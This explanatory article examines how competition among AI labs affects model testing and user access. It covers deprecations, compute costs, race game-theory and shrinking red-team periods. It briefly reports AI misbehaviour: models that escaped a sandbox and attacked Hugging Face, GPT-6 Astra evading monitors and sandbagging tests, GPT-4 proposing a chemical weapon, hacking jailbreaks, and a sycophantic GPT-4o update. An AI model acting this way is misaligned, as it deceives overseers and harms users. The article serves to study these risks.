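# Commercial pressure on AI labs: rushed releases and reduced access to models

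## What the concern is and how models reach users

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for the same users, business customers and investors. Critics say this competition pushes them to release models before testing them properly, and to change or withdraw models in ways that suit the company better than its users. One of the best-known disputes began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and removed eight older models from the app the same day. These included GPT-4o, until then the default model (the one that answers when the user has not chosen). The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI had allowed no notice period. Thousands of users complained, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and OpenAI's chief executive,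 Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back. By 12 August every paying user had it again. Free users could use only GPT-5, Entrepreneur reported.

### Two claims

Critics often combine two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that competition leads developers to spend less time and care on testing a model before release. The second is that it leads them to change, ration or remove models against users' interests.

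In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that July in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state criticizes the conditions under which OpenAI ran its experiments, but acknowledges that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases. The suit therefore bears on whether OpenAI was in too much of a hurry, and much less on whether it released any model with too little testing. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the attack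 a "warning shot" and says it has since tightened its controls.

The claim about reduced access concerns what happens after release. This includes replacement, retirement, and changes to settings or safety mechanisms that alter the model a user talks to, according to Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Wu argues that a newer version is not automatically a substitute for people who have built habits or work around the old one. A developer can therefore improve its models on every benchmark and still leave some users worse off.

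The two claims can conflict, because holding a model back gives its developer time to test it but prevents anyone outside the company from using it. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning those among the most capable in existence. Both decisions should reassure people worried about rushed testing, but they also limited access by keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Withdrawing a model can create the same conflict. OpenAI listed lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o, and if that is right, removing GPT-4o protected some users by taking away a model they valued.

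OpenAI disputes that wide access conflicts with safety. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if AI is widely distributed, because more of the world can then help build defences. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access, but that does not make the argument wrong.

Both claims can be true of a single launch. If a lab hurries a launch because of a rival's progress, the new model may go out with less testing and may also need the computing power that an older model was using.

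### From training to retirement

A developer first trains a model by using large numbers of specialised chips, often for months, to adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what follows into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people and organisations outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI says that its current requirements slow its releases. The order of the stages matters for the testing claim because a model can do harm well before customers get it, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did while still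 in the research stage.

Testers examine what a model can do, especially in areas such as hacking and biology. They also try to break its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Before launching its Fable 5 model, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff spend thousands of hours red-teaming it, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. A separate policy, the safety framework, sets out which results require which safeguards.

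Labs often release models gradually. GPT-5 went first to free users and to individual and team subscribers, with access for large companies and universities planned for later. In a restricted release, only selected users get the model, either temporarily or indefinitely.

The developer also decides whether the new model becomes the default. This choice affects more people than almost any other because many users never open the menu. Willison observed that many ChatGPT users had stayed with GPT-4o for a year and so missed a year of progress. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for 451 of them. Its successor was a set of models behind a router, software that picks a model for each request.

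Models keep changing after release, often under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and its reversal four days later, because the model had become too ready to agree with users. Smaller changes are easier to miss. GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time it spent on a question at its two lower settings. OpenAI also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and didn't correct this until 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who had picked longer thinking got less of it under the same label.

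The last steps are deprecation and retirement. A deprecated model still works, but its developer has announced plans to withdraw it. For models generally available to software developers, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the minimum at 60 days. Retirement is the withdrawal itself, after which software that still requests the model from Anthropic gets an error. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, by contrast, old conversations opened in GPT-5. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past ones publicly available again at some point.

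### Apps, model names and the cost of an answer

People can use the same model through a consumer app or an API, and a developer can remove it from one while keeping it in the other. In an app such as ChatGPT, the developer decides which models appear in the menu and which is used when the user doesn't choose. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model, and each request specifies which model to use. The removals of August 2025 affected only the app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, but the shutdown date for the remaining general-purpose versions in the API is 14 January 2027. A statement that OpenAI "retired" a model therefore needs to specify whether it means the app, the API or both.

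API customers also have to choose between two kinds of model name. A snapshot name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refers to a fixed version and usually includes a date. The developer can point an alias, such as gpt-5-mini, to a newer version at any time. Software that calls an alias gets improvements automatically, but may also suddenly behave differently. On 7 October 2026, for example, OpenAI updated chat-latest, an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans, and advised businesses to build on other models.

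The difference can confuse even professionals. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Clarification needed*, a developer whose product used the dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether a shutdown notice also covered the alias. It does, and OpenAI lists both names for withdrawal on 11 December 2026.

Users can also lose access to a version of a model when the alias for it is removed. For a time, API customers could use the alias chatgpt-4o-latest to reach the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed that alias in February 2026 and, Wu reports, has never offered a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o newer than the one from November 2024. As a result, even paying API customers can no longer use the version that ran in ChatGPT during the model's final months there.

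The cost of compute, the computing power needed to train models and answer requests, underlies all these choices. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and each piece requires a new round of calculation on expensive chips. Larger models generally need more calculation per piece, and reasoning models produce many pieces before the user sees any answer. Every question therefore costs the developer money, even when the user pays nothing. Keeping an old model available for a few users is also costly, because its weights take up memory on chips that could be serving a newer model.

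Developers openly cite cost and limited computing capacity as reasons for restricting or retiring models. When OpenAI's Sam Altman restored older models in August 2025, he limited the large GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI gave a similar reason in May 2026 for retiring two little-used models from ChatGPT. Cost also explains the fallback, a switch to another, usually weaker, model when a user reaches a limit or a filter flags a request. For instance, paying users who exhausted their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

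### Four possible causes, and how to tell them apart

When a developer releases a model early, holds it back, replaces it or withdraws it, the cause may be commercial pressure, scarce compute, a safety concern or a government order. Government orders are the easiest to identify. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision but disabled both models for every customer, saying it could not otherwise be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 that month is harder to classify, because the government had made a request, which a company can refuse more easily than an order.

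Each cause leads one to expect somewhat different evidence.

| Cause | Timing | Paying users | What brings access back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Near a rival's launch or a change in the company's finances | Keep the model, or regain it first | Customers complain or threaten to leave |
| Scarce compute | Near a launch or a surge in demand | Keep more access than free users | The developer obtains more chips |
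| Safety | After a test result or an incident | Lose access like everyone else | The developer fixes the fault |
| Government order | After a dated directive | Lose access if the order covers them | The government lifts the order |

How a lab treats paying users is often the best evidence of why it withdrew a model, because outsiders can observe it. OpenAI had voiced concern about emotional reliance on GPT-4o, but after removing the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, it restored access for subscribers within days and never removed the model from the API. A subscription does not make a risky chatbot safer, so safety is a poor explanation for the removal. Scarce compute is a better one, at least for the free users who did not regain access. Another motive was only loosely commercial. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Altman thought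 the old menu of models was a "very confusing mess" and wanted a system that chose for the user. OpenAI may simply have misjudged what its customers wanted.

The same evidence is much less useful for separating commercial pressure from scarce compute, since a company short of chips and a company chasing revenue will both prioritize subscribers. The two causes also overlap, because even if Anthropic is short of chips, giving them to new models ahead of old ones is a business decision that competition presumably influences.

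Internal documents and sworn testimony could settle such questions, but they are rare and mostly become public through lawsuits. In the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. This is evidence against the strongest version of the testing claim, that nobody inside ever slows a launch, but it doesn't show how much testing the other models received.

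The timing of a release is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it looks, because developers now ship so often that nearly any release will fall close to a rival's. In sixteen days of March 2026, OpenAI alone announced two new models for ChatGPT, two updates to an existing one and the retirement of a third family. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, fairly presented that launch as a bid to stay ahead in a "ruthless AI race". Proof that a company moved a date because of a competitor would be much stronger evidence than timing, but it again usually requires internal documents.

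Outsiders can also compare developers' stated reasons and promises with what they do later. In August 2025 Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, but OpenAI eventually gave about two weeks. Outsiders can also check whether a decision saves the company money. OpenAI said it cut thinking time because users prefer faster responses. That may well be true, but shorter thinking is also cheaper, so the explanation alone cannot rule out cost as a motive. Anthropic's pause, by contrast, has a financial cost. The company announced it eleven days after its stock market debut, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A reputation for caution has commercial value too, so the expense does not prove that safety was the motive, but it makes a simple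 rush for revenue unlikely.

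## Why competition could reduce safety and access

Anthropic's pause put it at a disadvantage because its competitors could keep working. Researchers study how cautious a developer can be without falling too far behind using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the best-known model.

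### The race model

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

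Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

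If e = 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the highest safety it can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05. It would gain nothing by doing so, because it can expect a payoff of 0.05 by letting the leader win. If the lead is 0.6, the leader can raise its safety to 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

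A leader with the smaller lead can't simply insist on full safety, because the runner-up could then win with safety just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth far more to the runner-up than the 0.2 it would get from the leader's success. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the other. Both can end up taking more risk than either would have chosen alone, and the risk is highest when the race is close.

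### More competitors, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when chance determines each team's capability. If e is 0.8 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, their formulas give the following risks.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 70% | 84% |
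| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The result on information is more surprising, because the risk is lowest when all the teams have no information. Frontier labs are closer to the bottom row of the table, since public releases and benchmarks show roughly who is ahead.

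Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys an AI system, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because a team in the older model sets its safety level once and can use what it knows only to judge how much safety it can maintain and still compete. Firms in the newer model interact repeatedly, so they can also use information to check on each other. AI labs release new systems every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point.

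### Several winners and repeated races

The 2013 model assumes that one team wins everything. But so far, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and models that anyone can download trail by only about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between labs without assuming a single winner. In the model, arriving early improves a lab's odds of a commercial prize by an amount that can range from nothing to near certainty. In the main scenario, three labs each put half of their compute into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs the risk is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If a head start matters half as much, the three labs cut the share of compute they spend on capability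 to 8%, and the risk falls to 49%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real risk, but they show why the size of the prize for being first matters so much.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having too many competitors is dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect the race to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

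The assumption of a single race is also doubtful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, pointed out that AI development may have no finish line. Companies would still hurry to stay ahead, but a company that expects to face the same rivals again has a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation.

Fudenberg and Koh find that two competing firms race when the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is low. When the risk is high, they hold back to let safety work catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable.

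*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, makes a similar argument with simpler mathematics, mainly about the United States and China. Suppose winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. If only one side builds, it gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 9 with probability p. When p exceeds 10%, building alone is worse than not building, so each side prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. However, each side will still build if the other does.

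These arguments provide little reassurance about ordinary releases. A chatbot that flatters its users or gives bad medical advice can harm many people without threatening the survival of its developer or rival labs, so the fear of a shared catastrophe gives labs no reason to delay releasing it.

For the most dangerous systems, several lab leaders do say they want to slow down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported. If the leaders mean it, what they lack is confidence in one another. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

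- more trust that others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone does
- a smaller loss for a company that is cautious alone
- a smaller gain for one that exploits the caution of others
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

Researchers disagree about how much one lab can slow its rivals by committing to caution first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can make that commitment convincingly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partly, and they may speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan is also sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much as before from going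 faster.

All of this is theory, and experiments on how people behave in such races are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. An Unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned the player more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that players facing a higher maximum would be more careful, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

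Players chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. These patterns fit the ratchet in the 2013 model, but the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only some analyses. Unlike AI labs, volunteers in a short game also have no customers, regulators or reputation to consider.

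### When caution pays

Safety work can make a product better, an effect missing from the 2013 model, in which safety only slows a team down and makes a disaster less likely. A company that lets an AI agent handle its files will pay more for one that reliably follows instructions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that his company has succeeded because businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's growth among business customers at least shows that a reputation for safety doesn't necessarily drive them away.

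However, customers can reward only what they can observe. They soon notice when a model is unreliable, but they can hardly judge whether the lab spent enough time testing the model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Askell and colleagues therefore expect market pressure for safety to be weaker for AI than for simpler products. Much of the harm from an unsafe model may also fall on people who never bought it.

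Liability and regulation can fill part of that gap. Askell and colleagues suggest that both help explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't compete by skipping safety tests. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds what it could pay. Legal and regulatory pressure on AI developers has begun to grow. California has sued OpenAI, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information on the safety of Anthropic's products. Anthropic told investors that the resulting scrutiny could force it to change how it tests and releases models, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

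Concern for reputation deters labs from taking safety shortcuts only if someone might discover them. In the race model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), careless teams have some chance of being exposed, after which nobody adopts their products. The deterrent therefore depends on outside testers, journalists and employees who speak up.

Delaying general release can also be valuable. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI that is good at finding security flaws. If everyone gets the AI at once, attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders have written, tested and installed a fix. Giving defenders the AI first produces a better result, even after subtracting what the lab loses by waiting. But the calculation assumes that the lab counts the defenders' welfare as part of its own payoff. A lab that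 cared only about its revenue would have much less reason to wait.

### What developers earn and owe

Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to release new models quickly. Its finances are unusually well documented because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. TechCentral.ie reported that more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. An earlier draft of the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

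Anthropic's customers can also leave easily. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Some large ones have promised a minimum, but others can cut their spending by sending fewer requests. By June, some companies were reconsidering how much they spend on AI and looking at cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

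Anthropic's costs are much harder to cut. By the end of September, it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion per quarter. Anthropic must pay much of the money even if customers use its models less than it expects.

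Even so, Anthropic has enough cash that it could survive a delayed release. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger TheZvi. The pressure comes more from the growth it needs to justify its commitments and share price. When its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, investors lowered their estimates of its value from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion.

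Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety can conflict with these goals. It warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its rules, so stricter enforcement would cost it money. These warnings confirm that a company that presents itself as putting safety first has a financial incentive to weaken its safeguards. They don't show that Anthropic has done so, because a prospectus has to list what might go wrong.

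OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, and outsiders know less about its finances. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) cited estimates that OpenAI's annual revenue rate would reach $15 billion to $20 billion by the end of 2025, up from $5.5 billion a year earlier. OpenAI had planned to go public in autumn 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* explained that listing first gives a company first access to investors' money and lets it set the benchmark for the industry. OpenAI nevertheless postponed its listing until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

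### How competition affects access

The same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety research. Gan points out that a lab that moves compute into one use has to take it from another. Competition can therefore reduce access even if nobody intends it, because a lab that fears falling behind has a reason to take chips from users and give them to researchers. Safety research can lose chips for the same reason. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its research and development compute to safety.

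Gan's model exaggerates how much competition reduces users' access. In the model, when there are four or more labs, each puts 95% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving none for customers. This happens because the model omits revenue from customers. Real labs need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they have to keep serving paying customers.

Free users are in a weaker position than businesses that pay by use, whose extra requests raise the developer's revenue along with its costs. Extra requests from a free user only raise costs, unless that person later subscribes or the company finds another way to earn money from them. A developer that is short of chips therefore has a reason to give free users smaller models and lower limits. It also has a reason to limit these cuts, because free users might subscribe and can easily try a rival's app.

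Competition widens access because customers are free to switch. Askell and colleagues note that a price war hurts the companies that fight it but mostly benefits their customers. The investment research firm Morningstar calculated that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026. Downloadable models add to the competitive pressure. In August 2026 they handled more than half of the text passing through Vercel, a platform that connects software developers to many models, up from 13% in April.

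Rivalry can also raise usage limits, since a subscriber who keeps running out of messages may switch to a service with higher limits. The money that investors put into competing labs also pays for data centres, which ease the computing shortages that lead labs to ration their models.

Cheaper and more plentiful AI is less helpful to people who depend on one particular model. Low prices may even hurt them by making it harder for a developer to justify keeping an old model running.

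## How long models are tested before release

If competition makes labs less careful, the effect is likely to show up in testing, because tests delay a launch and customers never see most of them. OpenAI gave outside experts six months to attack GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. Two years later, its testers reportedly had only days to examine its newest models. How much the shorter period matters depends on which parts of testing need more time.

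### The steps of testing

Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model at successive stages, and the last one may not be ready until shortly before launch. A lab in a hurry may have to test an earlier checkpoint and assume that the results still hold for the final one. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* warned that the released model's results might differ slightly from the published ones.

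Even when testing periods are long, evaluators may not test the version that is released. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examined early versions of GPT-4 but never had access to the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Repeating the tests late in training would address this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of repeating tests as a model "nears or completes training", but scores the policy zero for frequency because it sets no fixed interval.

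The lab then runs automated tests, which are large sets of prepared questions and tasks that software can score. A short schedule does the least damage here because computers can repeat a test overnight, but it leaves staff less time to write new tests and investigate odd results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's scores on a health test 19 days later because it had configured the test wrongly. Careful people make such mistakes even with plenty of time, but they have a better chance of catching them before launch. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and running the same tests for another month would not fix that.

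Red-teaming depends much more on time. OpenAI gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks early versions of GPT-4 during months of testing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). One tester, the chemist Andrew White, told the Financial Times (2023) that GPT-4 had proposed a potential chemical weapon at his request. He had given the model access to scientific papers and a list of chemical manufacturers, and it also found somewhere to have the substance made. Finding an attack like that takes time because a tester has to think of combining its several parts.

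A lab can make up for some lost time by hiring more testers, but not when each round of testing is meant to check the fixes made after the previous one. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, in four phases from early March to late June 2024. It launched the model in ChatGPT in May, so some of the testing took place after the launch, although the new voice features reached users later.

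Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also examine some models before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have had anything from no time to more than 20 working days. Evaluators with only a few days mostly have to use the tests they already have, while those with several weeks can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. When access is short, evaluators may therefore miss a dangerous ability, or overstate one because they had no time to check a surprising result.

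The kind of access evaluators get matters as well as how long they have. Most outside evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. Some also see the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether it couldn't do a task or refused. Deeper access would let them examine the model's internal calculations or train it further. Evaluators with no access before release have to use the commercial product, whose filters can hide what the underlying model can do. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper and longer access takes developers' staff time, risks leaking secrets and can interfere with release dates, but they think companies could manage most of these problems with methods other industries already use.

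Managers then review the results and decide whether to launch. If they have already announced a date, delaying the launch to fix a problem that testers find in the last week would disappoint customers. Windows Central reported that OpenAI planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it had the safety results. This suggests that managers expected good results, though it doesn't prove the company would have ignored bad ones.

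The last step is writing the system card. This requires final results from everyone else, so the card can easily be late when other steps overrun. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell which tests the developer ran or on which version of the model.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups had recently been given just days, sometimes less than a week, to evaluate models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one person testing a model at the time called this "reckless". People involved blamed OpenAI's wish to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

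Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's summary of the report, so a test lasting a few days would presumably have missed them. Testers have learned a lot since then, however, and those who spent months attacking GPT-4 know where to start with its successors. A week of testing in 2025 probably revealed more than a week in 2022.

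OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also responded to the complaint that it tested checkpoints instead of finished models, saying the two were nearly identical.

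Automation is a good answer to the complaint that familiar tests took less time, but it does little to answer the complaint that OpenAI had left some tests out. The company had committed to fine-tuning models for its safety tests, or training them further on specialised material such as biology, to find out what a determined criminal might get from them. The Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning and that it was open about its methods.

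The contrast between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change, because GPT-4 was an unusually large step and OpenAI had little experience of testing anything like it. It is fairer to compare o3, the model OpenAI was about to release, with its predecessor, o1. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with o1 and described it as "relatively little time". That supports the anonymous sources' claim that testing time has shrunk.

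Later evidence is mixed. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but Charnock and colleagues found that two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week to test the model.

| Model | Launch | Time for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months for the expert red team |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week for METR, with an earlier checkpoint |
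| o3 | April 2025 | "Relatively little time" for METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week for Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute |

These figures cover different kinds of testing and leave out work inside the companies. They do show that outside testers often got days or weeks in 2025, and that the time didn't shrink with every release. Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, gave evaluators one of the shortest periods, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

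In 2026, developers have tended to report the amount of effort spent on testing more than the number of days it lasted. Anthropic reported "thousands of hours" of red-teaming before Fable 5, but 75 people working full-time could do 3,000 hours in a week. That would be a serious effort, though it would leave less time to find unexpected problems than two months of testing.

Short tests can still reveal weak safeguards. Before the public release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for hacking, which are methods of getting around the model's safeguards that work on many different hacking requests. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. A company that wants to call its model safe needs evaluators to try to break its safeguards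 and fail, but even a week of failed attempts proves much less than one success.

By the time it released GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI required a model to pass tests of whether it respects its instructions and limits before employees could use it. Astra then went through a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6. OpenAI introduced many of these controls after the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have changed the company's testing more than competition did.

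### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a bad release that got through testing. The company explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which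 had been limiting flattery.

As well as complimenting users, the resulting model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the employees who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had been discussing for some time without adding a test for it to the release process. Without such a test, managers had to weigh good results against a few colleagues' unease, and they decided to release the update.

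OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company didn't announce it in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

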